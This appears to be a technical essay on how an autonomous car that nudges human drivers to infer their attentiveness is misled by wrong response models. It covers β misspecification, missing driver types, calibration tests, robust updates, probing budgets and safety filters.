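Whether more data fixes a wrong model depends on the error. Suppose the robot nudges the same attentive driver repeatedly, each reaction is independent of the others, and the assumed β of 1 is again too high.

Each time the driver brakes, the robot adds 2 to the log odds of "attentive" (in natural logarithms), and each time the driver holds speed it subtracts 2, when the correct amount is 0.5. The driver is attentive and brakes more often than not, so the belief ends at the right answer, but the early beliefs are far too confident. After five nudges, there is a 7% chance that the driver has braked at most once, which leaves the robot's belief in "attentive" at 0.0025 or less. With exactly one brake, the correct belief would be 0.18. On average, the log-probability of the true state is 0.36 bits lower after five nudges than at the start, and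 it takes nearly 20 nudges to return to its starting value.

If the planner's model omits the driver's true type, more probing may not correct the resulting error. Suppose the driver is attentive but refuses to yield, and brakes in response to only 10% of nudges. The planner's model includes only attentive drivers, who brake at 88% of nudges, and distracted drivers, who brake at 12%. Each nudge multiplies the odds of "distracted" by about 5 on average, so after five nudges they are typically about 3,000 to 1. Further nudges only raise the probability the planner assigns to "distracted," even though the driver is attentive.

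Waiting is still the right decision here, although sounding the horn or flashing the lights would be pointless. The robot crashes when a different type of driver is missing from its model. Suppose a driver brakes in surprise at 60% of nudges but closes the gap whenever the robot tries to merge. The robot's belief converges on "attentive", so it merges and the driver closes the gap.

With independent observations, belief concentrates on whichever hypothesis diverges least from the truth, a general rule that dates to work by Berk in 1966. For the driver who refuses to yield, the divergence is 0.003 bits for "distracted" and 2.31 bits for "attentive", so each nudge adds an average of 2.3 bits of evidence for "distracted", the wrong answer. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which an observer who considers only hypotheses A and B watches data from a third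 source, C, and becomes certain of A because A's predictions are closer to the data than B's.

Certainty therefore means only that the robot has ruled out the other hypotheses on its list. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), a study of agents that choose among a list of possible opponent types, warns that beliefs over such types "are no measure of truth". In one example, an opponent alternates between left and right, while the agent considers only "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Each hypothesis predicts about half the moves correctly but gives every move it predicts a probability of 1. By the third move the opponent has contradicted both, so both have probability zero and Bayes' rule can no longer update the agent's beliefs.

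The wrong β was harmless in the long run only because the two types of driver prefer opposite actions. With a single assumed β, the robot eventually classes any driver who brakes at more than half of the nudges as attentive, and noise alone never moves a driver's long-run braking rate across 50%. Suppose instead that θ is how much the driver cares about avoiding a collision. Braking is worth 4 units more than holding speed to a cautious driver and 1 unit more to a casual one. At a true β of 0.25, the cautious driver brakes at 73% of nudges, which is exactly what a planner with β = 1 predicts for the casual driver, so the robot will become certain that every cautious driver is casual.

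### When the robot's actions decide what it learns

So far the robot has repeated one nudge. If it changes its nudges as its belief changes, the data change too, and so does the hypothesis that fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study this situation for economic agents. One of their examples is a monopolist who believes demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If demand is curved, the line that fits best depends on the prices the monopolist charges.

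In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best given its belief, and its belief is the best fit to the data that the strategies produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. Continued experimentation does not guarantee a correct belief, because the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses.

Suppose a driver ignores slight nudges but brakes for deep ones, and the planner's model does not include this type of driver. If the robot nudges deeply when it believes the driver is attentive and slightly when it believes they are distracted, the driver's reactions confirm whichever belief it holds, and the early reactions determine which one it keeps. The 2016 planner behaved similarly, backing off from drivers who seemed distracted. If the robot instead nudges slightly when it believes the driver is attentive and deeply when it does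 not, the reactions undermine whichever belief it holds, and its belief keeps switching.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows that the pattern that occurs depends on which hypothesis the evidence favours, on average, under the actions each belief leads to. Its theorems cover long sequences of decisions, but a merging car gets only a handful of reactions from each driver, so the practical danger is that the planner becomes confident in a wrong belief after a few nudges.

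### Wrong noise levels

The best evidence on wrong values of β comes from robots that learn what a person wants. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people who showed a robot how to cross a grid of coloured cells, chose between two routes, or stopped the robot partway. The robot inferred from this feedback how much the person liked each colour. Assuming β = 1 worked badly when the simulated people were noisier than β = 1 implies, while a β fitted to 20 pieces of feedback did almost as well as the true value.

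Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain that if people never make mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. But if a person does make a mistake, the modelled probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the nudging example, the model gives an attentive driver a 0.38 probability of holding speed at β = 0.25, 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 2.

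They conclude that a designer who cannot estimate β accurately should err on the low side. This is good advice for interpreting feedback the robot already has, but less so for deciding whether to probe, because a low β makes probes look worthless. In the merging example, the robot forgoes 3.2 if it underestimates β and loses 0.66 if it overestimates it. The low value is still safer, because it leads to a missed merge rather than a collision.

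β also changes which question looks most informative. When the simulated people were very consistent, demonstrations taught the robot most; when they were noisy, comparisons did. Ghosal and colleagues then corrected β separately in choosing the query and in interpreting the answer. In one setting, where people were good at comparisons and bad at demonstrations, the correct β mattered a great deal for choosing the query. In another, where the default overestimated every β, interpretation had a significant effect.

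Seven people also gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. A fitted β performed better than the default value for demonstrations, made little difference for comparisons, and helped most when the robot chose its own queries. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit is, and answering a robot's question differs from reacting to a car that drifts toward your lane.

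Fitting β corrects for only some kinds of error. In the simulations, it helped with shortsighted people, who undervalue later rewards, but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Some biased behaviour fitted all the candidate rewards about equally well, so no value of β could recover the true one.

### Missing reward features

Suppose attentive drivers brake at only 40% of nudges, instead of 88%, when another car is close behind them, and the planner's reward function has no feature for the car behind. When such a driver holds speed, the robot lowers its belief in "attentive" from 0.5 to 0.12. The correct value is 0.41, if distracted drivers behave as modelled. Nudging again does not correct the error while the other car stays where it is, because the planner eventually classes a driver who brakes at fewer than half of the nudges as distracted. The missing feature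 therefore has the same effect as a missing driver type, but only when another car is close behind.

A model that is too simple limits what a robot can learn, even from well-chosen questions. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a robot that learns simulated people's preferences by asking questions. Its best method of choosing questions cut the number needed to reach a 10% error rate from 958 to 413. But when the robot assumed that reward was a weighted sum of features, the error levelled off above 10% even with that method. A Gaussian process, a flexible model that does not make this assumption, kept improving.

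*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes asking about features that a person's teaching left unclear. This works when the model includes the feature and only its weight is uncertain. No question or nudge can estimate the weight of a feature the model leaves out.

### Drivers who know less than the model assumes

Sadigh and colleagues model the driver as knowing the robot's plan, so a robot about to cut in can mistake an attentive driver for a distracted one if the driver has not yet seen any sign of the move.

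This mistake can do more harm than a wrong β. Suppose that, for the second before the robot cuts in, the model predicts that attentive drivers brake with probability 0.88 and distracted ones with probability 0.12. In reality, both brake with probability 0.12, so the true mutual information is zero. The identity gives 0 − 1.10 + 0.47 = −0.63 bits, while the planner computes +0.47. The loss is largest when the driver is attentive, because the log-probability of "attentive" then falls by 1.7 bits on average before the robot has done anything for the driver to react to.

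### People who change because the robot probed them

A probe can change the state it measures. Suppose a nudge works as modelled with β = 1, except that a third of the attentive drivers who brake resent the nudge and close the gap when the robot merges. The robot still learns correctly who was attentive, and the realised information gain is the full 0.47 bits. But a driver who brakes now makes room with probability 0.59, not 0.88. Merging after the driver brakes therefore has an expected reward of −2.4, and the nudge has a value of −1.2 instead of the computed 3.2.

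The nudge becomes useless once about 24% of those drivers take offence. Checking the realised-gain identity does not reveal this problem, because the belief about the driver's original state is accurate and the error is in the prediction of what the driver will do next.

The 2016 driving study did not test whether people accept being probed, so it gives no estimate of how many drivers would take offence. Simulations offer some evidence that early actions have lasting effects. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, an agent played 78 simple two-player games against opponents whose true type was always among the types it considered. It usually identified the type within 20 rounds, often within five. Its starting belief still affected its long-run payoff, because that belief influenced its first moves and the opponents adapted to them. A robot's early probes can likewise have lasting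 effects even if it later identifies the person correctly.

### People who are teaching the robot

People may also change their behaviour to be understood. Dragan contrasts an expert, who maximises their own reward, with a teacher, who maximises b′(θ*), the robot's belief in the true state after seeing what the teacher does. If two places are equally good, the teacher visits both, but the expert heads for the nearer one and the robot may never learn about the other.

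A robot can mistake ordinary behavior for teaching or teaching for ordinary behavior, and the first mistake is more dangerous. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes ordinary walking lowers its belief that grass is allowed to one third. A robot that assumes teaching lowers it to zero, and if the person was just walking, the robot may have permanently ruled out the correct answer.

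They prove a general version for any task in which the person and the robot want the same outcome. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher adapts to that robot. With an ordinary person, the same robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its assumption is correct. Treating a teacher as an ordinary person is therefore never worse than treating an ordinary person as a teacher.

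Milli and Dragan tested whether a robot infers rewards worse when it wrongly assumes people are teaching than when it wrongly assumes they are not. They used recordings of 60 people moving through small grids in which tiles of some colours lost them points. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned points for what a learner would gain from watching them. As predicted, wrongly assuming teaching was significantly worse. But even when people were teaching, the robot that expected teaching inferred the rewards no better than the one that did not.

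The teaching model had been tuned to these people and predicted their moves fairly well. Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people differ in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts the robot that expects teaching more than it hurts the robot that doesn't. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. As in the example of the 75% model, better predictions did not lead to better inferences. The participants believed they were teaching another person, and no robot was probing them, so the study does not show how a driver would signal to a car that nudged.

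### Why maximising information seeks out the model's errors

A planner picks the probe with the highest computed gain, so it tends to favor probes that the model overrates. Suppose ten candidate probes would each really gain 0.2 bits, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The highest estimate will be about 0.35 bits on average. With a hundred candidates, it will be about 0.45 bits, so the planner overestimates the gain of its chosen probe by more when it compares more candidates.

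The errors are also systematic. Expected information gain is high where the model predicts very different reactions from different types of people. Those are its most confident predictions, and a confident prediction does the most damage to the belief when it is wrong. Suppose the difference in reward between braking and holding speed is proportional to how far the robot intrudes, and the planner again assumes β = 1 when the truth is 0.25:

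| Depth of nudge | Computed gain (bits) | Realised gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Original | 0.47 | −0.27 |
| Double | 0.87 | −0.58 |

The planner chooses the deepest nudge, which is the worst of the four. The designer also has the least data on deep nudges, because human drivers rarely make them. If a learned predictor conditions on the robot's action instead of treating it as an intervention, this inflates the computed gain further, from 0.30 to 0.49 bits in the earlier example.

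Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, trace this fragility to the information gain's dependence on the response model in two places. The model determines how likely each reaction is and what the robot would conclude from it. An error in the model therefore affects both the predicted reactions and the conclusions the robot is expected to draw, and the two remain consistent with each other.

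### Evidence from experimental design

Most research on this problem concerns scientific experiments, where the "probe" is a measurement and nobody reacts to it. Catanach and Das warn that a designer with a wrong model may keep choosing similar experiments and end up with poor data. Their examples are a spring-mass-damper system and a model of an F-16 aircraft. Yang, Chen and Wu (2025), in *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe the same two symptoms, biased estimates and repetitive experiments, and study them in a simulated search for the source of a contaminant spreading through a fluid. A robot would have the same problem if it kept repeating one kind of nudge because that nudge always looked informative.

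Several groups have developed design methods that are less sensitive to a wrong model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), for example, replaces Bayes' rule with a more general update. Its measure of information gain, like the standard one, can never be negative, so it cannot show that an experiment is likely to do harm.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) analyses what happens when a learner has to use its model in situations other than the ones it chose to learn from. A probing robot is in this position, since it learns from nudges and then has to predict drivers during ordinary merges. The paper splits the average squared prediction error into three parts: the error of the best model the learner could fit, the distance between that model and the one it fitted, and a term that depends on whether those two errors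 point the same way.

For example, suppose the best available model predicts 1 m/s² too little braking in a merge, a squared error of 1. If data from nudges shift the fitted model 0.5 m/s² toward even less braking, the squared error rises to 2.25, whereas an equal shift toward more braking lowers it to 0.25. Two equally informative probes can therefore leave the robot with very different predictions, and expected information gain does not distinguish between them. The decomposition holds for any regression problem, including one about people, but it does not show which nudges would shift a driver model in the helpful direction.

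## Choosing a model, testing it and limiting the damage

Every response model is wrong about some drivers, so a designer has to choose one whose errors the planner can tolerate, measure those errors, and limit the damage they cause. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares a reward-based driver model with neural networks that predict a driver's actions without assuming any goals.

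### The 2019 merging experiment

A simulated robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with a human-driven car behind it in the middle or left lane. Two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. The robot gets the highest reward by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who makes room if the robot begins to merge. Waiting for the human to pass is safe but slow. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up behind the human and tried to make them move over. That version could not distinguish good models from bad ones, because even wrong predictions nearly always had the human moving over.

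The reward-based model was the leader-follower model of Sadigh and colleagues. The robot learned the weights on features such as distance to the other car, distance to the lane edges and forward progress. The simulated driver used the same features and planned as the model assumed, so only the weights were unknown.

The alternative was a "black box", a network with three layers of 128 units. It took both cars' recent motion and the robot's plan, and predicted the human's plan. Both models started from recordings of the human driving alone. Swamy and colleagues then trained the network on three kinds of data:

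- **Off-policy:** encounters in which the robot drove near the human at constant speed.
- **On-policy:** encounters in which the robot planned with its current network, recorded the reactions, retrained and repeated.
- **Idealised exploration:** on-policy data plus encounters in which the robot followed the plan that would be best if it already knew the driver. A real robot could not collect these.

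With no interaction data, the robot with the reward-based model already tended to merge in front. The recordings of solitary driving had left some weight on avoiding collisions, so the model predicted that a driver would slow for a car cutting in. The network's training data contained no reactions, so it predicted almost the same human motion whatever the robot did, and its robot waited. Off-policy data did not help the network, because a car at constant speed barely affects other drivers. On-policy data did not help either, because the robot never tried to merge and so collected no examples of drivers making room. Only idealised exploration brought the network up to the reward-based model's level, and that took about ten times as much data. A robot that learned by trial and error, with no driver model, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

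Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the reward-based model's assumptions. One driver could not see into blind spots, one planned a single step ahead instead of five, and one swerved away as soon as the robot angled toward their lane. Another drove aggressively and tried to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based model generally performed better at first. The network, now with idealised exploration where possible, eventually matched it in most cases but did not outperform it.

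The reward-based model's predictions were often wrong, but the errors happened to offset a weakness in the planner, which looked only five steps ahead. The model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than they did, so merging seemed beneficial within five steps. The robot merged, which was the better choice over the whole drive. With more accurate predictions, merging did not seem beneficial soon enough, so the robot waited. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough of the right data would usually do better, and that in another task the same kind of error could worsen the decisions of a planner that looks only a few steps ahead.

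The experiment does not show which model is better for probing, because it measured reward and the robot kept no belief about a hidden state. An error that encourages a high-reward merge can make the robot's belief wrong. For example, a robot that wrongly expects an aggressive driver to slow down will take the lack of slowing as a sign of distraction. Both models also predicted a single reaction, but updating a belief with Bayes' rule requires the probability of each possible reaction. The failure of on-policy training does apply to probing, so a designer who starts with a learned predictor has to schedule some nudges regardless of their computed value.

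### Later tests of both kinds of model

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) compared similar models as training partners in the cooking game *Overcooked*. Some agents trained with partners that imitated human recordings, and others with a structured partner that chose a task, planned how to do it and made human-like mistakes. The study scored the agents on average reward with new simulated partners and on "unit tests", which were short hand-written situations, such as one where the partner stands still.

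Agents trained with structured partners tended to do worse overall. A single structured partner helped an agent cope with unusual arrangements of objects in the kitchen, but this advantage disappeared when training games started from situations in human recordings. When the structured model itself played as the robot, it passed 86% of the unit tests with unusual situations and 95% of those with unusual partners, far more than the trained agents. A model can behave sensibly in rare situations without being the best partner to train against. Starting training from recorded situations raised unit-test scores, but average reward stayed the same or fell.

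Real traffic has been harder on the reward-based model. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues and fitted it to 5,581 lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of them, or 41%, apparently because it tried to reward drivers for deviating from their preferred speed. Each of the 3,279 models that remained then drove in the situation it had been fitted to:

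| What the fitted model did | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Hit another car | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

With failed fits included, the procedure reproduced the human's manoeuvre in 24% of cases. The test favoured the models by giving them the future paths of all surrounding cars. But the models planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of the crashes, and always took the best action, with no noise. The recordings also contain no probes, so the study does not measure how well the models predict reactions to probes.

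*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the usual rule for choosing between imitation and a reward-based model. Imitation works when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones, while scarce data or unfamiliar situations require the stronger assumptions of a reward-based model. Data on probes are scarce and the situations they create are unfamiliar, so the rule favours starting with a reward-based model. The motorway results are a reason to test its reward on real drivers before planning with it.

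### The four families side by side

| Family | Data needed | Assumption about the person | Computing cost | Typical error in the computed worth | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | Hundreds of labelled reactions | Chooses better actions more often; mistakes are independent | Low for a short list of actions | Too high if β is too high or mistakes repeat | Unlikely reactions occur more often than predicted |
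| Leader-follower | Demonstrations, plus labelled reactions for each hidden state | Knows the robot's plan and adapts to it | A nested optimisation for each hidden state; near real time with one person | Too high for moves the person cannot foresee | Predicted reactions come late or never |
| Game equilibrium | Recordings of both parties, which may still not determine the costs | Anticipates the robot and follows a convention the solver has found | High: in Hu and Fisac's planner, 0.5 s per step with one person and 4 s with three | Too low or too high if a convention is missing | Some drivers consistently do the opposite of the prediction |
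| Learned predictor | Very large traffic logs, plus deliberate nudges | Reacts as drivers in the log did | Heavy training, then a forecast for each candidate plan | Too high if drivers in the log nudged mainly beside attentive people | Accurate on the log, but fewer people brake when the robot nudges at random |

The computation times are not strictly comparable, because Hu and Fisac's include planning over future beliefs, which would slow down any model family. A designer can also combine families, for example by using a learned predictor for ordinary traffic and a small reward-based model for reactions to probes.

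### Testing on reactions to real probes

The designer should test the model on drivers' reactions to the robot's own probes. On a test track or in a simulator with human drivers, the car makes the nudges its planner would choose, but at random times, so that a nudge does not itself seem to be evidence that the driver is attentive. The designer also needs independent evidence of each driver's hidden state, such as eye-tracker data confirming that a task distracted the driver. The test drivers should be people whose reactions were not used to fit the model. Otherwise, the model can score well by learning individual drivers' habits.

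Siebinga and colleagues recommend first checking whether the model predicts the right manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lane, and then comparing details within each manoeuvre, such as the gap to the car ahead and the time to collision. An average distance error can fail to distinguish a wrong manoeuvre from a small difference in how the right one is carried out. A predicted path may lie only a metre or two from the human's path and still pass through a car in the next lane.

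The next step is to check that the model is calibrated, meaning that events with a predicted probability of 88% happen about 88% of the time. The designer has to check each hidden state separately, because errors for different states can cancel out. Suppose the designer tests the noisy-rational model from the nudging example, with β = 1, on 200 new drivers, half of them attentive and half distracted. The car nudges each driver once, and 74 of the attentive drivers and 30 of the distracted ones brake.

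| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers who brake | 50% | 52% |
| Attentive drivers who brake | 88% | 74% |
| Distracted drivers who brake | 12% | 30% |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Worth of the nudge | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The overall braking rate looks fine, but the model is too confident about both groups. To get the realised gain, the designer averages log₂ [b′(θ) / b(θ)] over the test drivers, using each driver's true state. Here 144 reactions point the right way and each adds 0.817 bits, while 56 point the wrong way and each subtracts 2.069:

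(144 × 0.817 − 56 × 2.069) / 200 = 0.01 bits

The 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.19, so the test rules out the predicted 0.47. With 20 drivers instead of 200, the interval would extend more than 0.5 bits on either side of the estimate, too wide to tell a useful probe from a harmful one.

The nudge is also worth less than predicted. The robot merges beside every driver who brakes, gaining 10 in 74 cases and losing 20 in 30. If attentive drivers make room, the net gain is 140 units over 200 nudges, or 0.7 per nudge. A planner that relied on the predicted 3.2 would accept a nudge with a penalty of 2 and lose 1.3 on average. The drivers' reactions contain about 0.14 bits of information, so refitting the model could recover most of what the robot is missing. The designer should then check the refitted model on new drivers, since these 200 are no longer an independent test.

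### Testing the whole planner

A predictor that is more accurate on recorded data does not always produce better driving. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found this in *Closing the Loop* when they combined several trajectory predictors with two planners in the nuPlan simulator. In some cases, networks with up to 86% fewer parameters produced equal or better driving. The consistency of a predictor's forecasts from one moment to the next also mattered. With two other planners, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a substantial gap between accuracy on fixed recordings and driving performance.

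In Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations, the other cars replayed their recorded motion regardless of what the robot did. That makes predictors easier to compare, but the replayed drivers can't react to a nudge. A test of probing needs simulated people who react, and their behavior should come from a different family of models than the planner's own. In Hu and Fisac's simulations, both came from the same family.

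A designer could test a planner that uses a noisy-rational model against drivers who repeat their mistakes, drivers who follow the Intelligent Driver Model, level-2 drivers who expect the robot to yield, and the altered drivers of Swamy and colleagues. For each, the designer should record the realised information gain as well as the reward, because a robot can earn a good reward even when its belief about the driver is inaccurate. The comparison should include a car that only watches and a car that nudges on a fixed schedule without a response model. Of these two, the 2016 user study included only the car that watches.

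Unit tests like those in the *Overcooked* study can cover cases that rarely occur in random simulations. A designer might write separate tests for a driver who never reacts, one who brakes for a pedestrian just as the robot nudges, and one who brakes and then closes the gap. The tests could require the robot to back off and its belief to stay below a set level.

### Re-estimating β on the road

Testing leaves errors that only appear with a particular driver, and a robot can detect some of them as it drives. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as a second hidden quantity and update a joint belief:

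b′(β, θ) ∝ P(u_H | x, β, θ) · b(β, θ)

β can be interpreted as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person. When no value of θ fits the person's movements well, the belief shifts toward low β and the predictions spread out. About ten values of β are enough. After each update, the robot moves a little probability back toward the other values, so old evidence fades and the estimate can change.

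Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same room. In some walks, people stepped around a coffee spill the robot did not know about. The robot that re-estimated β usually kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, the re-estimating robot was several seconds faster than the other two and kept a similar distance from people. When the model was complete, re-estimating β did not worsen the results.

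In the nudging example, suppose β is either 0.25 or 1, and all combinations of β and θ are equally likely at first. A driver brakes in response to three of five nudges. If the robot assumes β = 1, its belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.88 and it merges. If the robot is uncertain about β, the driver's inconsistent reactions raise the probability of β = 0.25 to 0.83. Its belief that the driver is attentive then reaches 0.665, just below the two thirds needed to merge.

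This guard does not detect people whose behavior consistently fits the wrong hypothesis. If an attentive driver refuses to yield and holds speed five times, the same calculation gives a 99% probability of "distracted" and raises the probability of β = 1 to 0.84, so the robot becomes more confident in its model.

The quadcopter study also assumed that people do not react to the robot. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) kept that assumption in a driving planner to save computing time, then simulated a driver who did react. The unmodelled reactions lowered the estimate of β, which made the robot's predictions less certain. Greater uncertainty is a sensible fallback for avoiding collisions but of little use to a probing robot, which would treat the driver's response only as noise. Re-estimating β helps a probing planner only if the underlying model already includes reactions to the robot.

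### A type for drivers who fit no other

A designer can also add a "none of these" type to the hidden states and give it a vague prediction, such as braking at half of all nudges. The robot treats this type as unsafe to merge beside. In the nudging example, evidence for the new type accumulates when a driver brakes at 28% to 72% of nudges, because 50% then fits better than 12% or 88%.

This range includes the driver described earlier who brakes at 60% of nudges and then closes the gap. On average, each of this driver's reactions adds 0.34 bits of evidence for "none of these" over "attentive". But if "none of these" starts at 10% probability, it takes six or seven nudges to become as probable as "attentive", which is more than most merges allow.

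The extra type also makes probing look less valuable. With the same 10% and the rest split evenly, braking raises the belief in "attentive" to 0.79 instead of 0.88, and the nudge's computed value falls from 3.2 to 1.9. The robot therefore skips some nudges that would have been worthwhile if every driver were attentive or distracted.

A driver who brakes at 10% of nudges still looks distracted, because the "distracted" type fits them better than the vague type does. Recording more about each reaction can help. For example, a driver who holds speed while looking straight at the robot does not fit "distracted", but a model that records only braking cannot account for gaze.

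### Learning less from each reaction

Another guard weakens the belief update itself. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly each hypothesis explains the reaction:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · exp(−ω · ℓ_θ(u_H))

The learning rate ω sets how much each reaction counts. If the loss ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and ω is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. The method mainly uses a loss that gives less weight to observations far from what the model predicts. The weighting function drops to about a third of its maximum at three times the typical distance. In a simulated search for two signal sources with some corrupted readings, the standard method failed to locate both sources, while the generalised method explored more widely and found them.

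That loss depends on how the log-probability changes with small changes in the observation, so it suits continuous observations, such as braking force or steering angle, better than discrete ones, such as whether a driver brakes or holds speed. The update also gives unexpected observations little weight, which is appropriate for a faulty sensor reading but risky with people, because a driver's sudden swerve may reveal behavior that the robot's model lacks. A designer who uses this update should log the discounted reactions and look for patterns in them.

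Abdulsamad and colleagues derive a weaker update from a game against an imaginary opponent. The designer chooses a probe, and the opponent then chooses the least informative reality that lies within a set divergence of the model. The best update against this opponent raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)^α

The information gain to maximise becomes

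I_α(u_R) = α / (α − 1) · log₂ Σ_{u_H} [ Σ_θ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)^α ]^{1/α}

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary expected information gain. As α approaches 0, the gain of every probe goes to zero.

With α = 0.5, the nudge's computed gain is 0.28 bits instead of 0.47. The worst-case guarantee is lower because it also subtracts α/(1 − α) times the allowed divergence between the model and reality. For the 200 test drivers, the average divergence is 0.14 bits and the multiplier is 1, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.14 bits. Updating on their reactions with α = 0.5 does yield 0.14 bits, compared with 0.01 under Bayes' rule.

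The value 0.5 happens to suit these drivers, but the designer has to choose α before seeing how they react. With α = 0.25, braking would raise the belief in "attentive" only to 0.62, so the robot would never merge and would lose the 0.7 units that the nudge was actually worth. The held-out reactions are the natural data for choosing α, although a value tuned to ordinary nudges may not suit deeper ones.

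Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two statistical problems with deliberately wrong noise models, running 10,000 simulated experiments on each. In the first, which compared response rates in two groups, the typical error of the estimates fell from 0.106 with standard design to 0.071 at the best α, then rose at smaller values of α. In the second, a regression problem, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. Neither test involved people or subjects who respond to being tested.

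Their planner also addresses an optimiser's tendency to pick whichever design has the most overestimated gain. It draws designs at random, favouring those with high estimates, instead of always taking the highest. In a ten-dimensional regression problem with 256 outer samples, the average shortfall from the best design was 0.02, compared with 0.28 for an ordinary optimiser. The random draw corrects for errors caused by simulating too few outcomes, but not for a wrong model, since more samples from a wrong model only reproduce its predictions more precisely.

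### Limits on how much the robot may probe

A designer can also restrict probing directly. Naveed and colleagues' planner prepares plans in pairs, an informative one and a backup that simply continues the task. It checks that both are safe, compares their predicted costs, and counts the difference against a fixed exploration budget. From the informative plans that fit the budget, it picks the one predicted to reduce uncertainty the most, with a discount for longer plans. If none qualifies, it follows a backup plan or continues with the last plan it verified.

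The budget limits the predicted extra cost, which Naveed and colleagues point out may differ from the realised cost. For the drag and tyre friction they study, the gap comes from physics and disturbances, whereas for a driver it comes from the response model. If the model predicts that a nudge costs 0.2 units and the budget is 1, the robot may nudge five times. If drivers respond by closing gaps and each nudge actually costs 0.6, the total cost is 3 units. Subtracting the measured cost from the budget after each nudge would stop the robot after two.

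A fixed cap on nudges per driver is cruder but does not depend on the model. It limits both the annoyance to the driver and the false confidence that builds up when a robot treats repeated reactions as independent evidence. A cap of one rules out plans whose nudges are worthwhile only in combination, such as the earlier pair at β = 0.25.

### Safety filters that do not rely on the response model

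None of these guards prevents a collision by itself, because each still depends on predicting what the driver will probably do. A safety filter instead accounts for everything the driver could do within fixed physical limits. Hu and colleagues describe the general form, called shielding. The designer computes a set of safe states and a fallback manoeuvre that keeps the car inside the set whatever the driver does. Before each planned action, the filter checks whether any possible driver action could take the car out of the set, and if so, it uses the fallback instead.

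The guarantee holds for any β and any type of driver, but it depends on the assumed limits, the model of how the cars move, and accurate measurements of their positions and speeds. Suppose the robot is following a car, both are travelling at 25 m/s, and the robot can brake at 6 m/s². If the driver ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², they need 39 metres to stop and the robot needs 52, so the filter has to keep a gap of at least 13 metres, even with no reaction delay. If the designer had assumed that the driver could brake at no more than 6 m/s², the filter would require no gap, and the guarantee would fail when the driver braked harder than that in an emergency.

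Planning for the worst case also makes the car cautious. An ordinary planner doesn't account for the filter and repeatedly chooses actions that trigger it, which causes abrupt manoeuvres and wastes time. Hu and colleagues' planner uses its predictions of the driver to predict when the filter would intervene and avoid triggering it. In simulated driving, with 50 trials in each scenario, it improved performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that only penalised getting too close. If a prediction is wrong, the drive becomes less efficient, but the filter still prevents the collision.

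The filter prevents a probing robot from making any nudge that would be safe only if the driver reacted to it. In dense traffic, those nudges may be the best way to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones, so the robot has to merge with less information or wait.

The filter can also cut a nudge short, and the belief update must then use the movement the car actually made. Suppose the robot plans a full nudge but the filter stops it halfway. The model predicts that attentive drivers brake with probability 0.88 after a full nudge and 0.73 after half of one. If the driver holds speed, the robot's belief that the driver is attentive should fall from 0.5 to 0.27. A robot that updates on its original plan will lower the belief to 0.12, which is too low because the driver saw only half the nudge.
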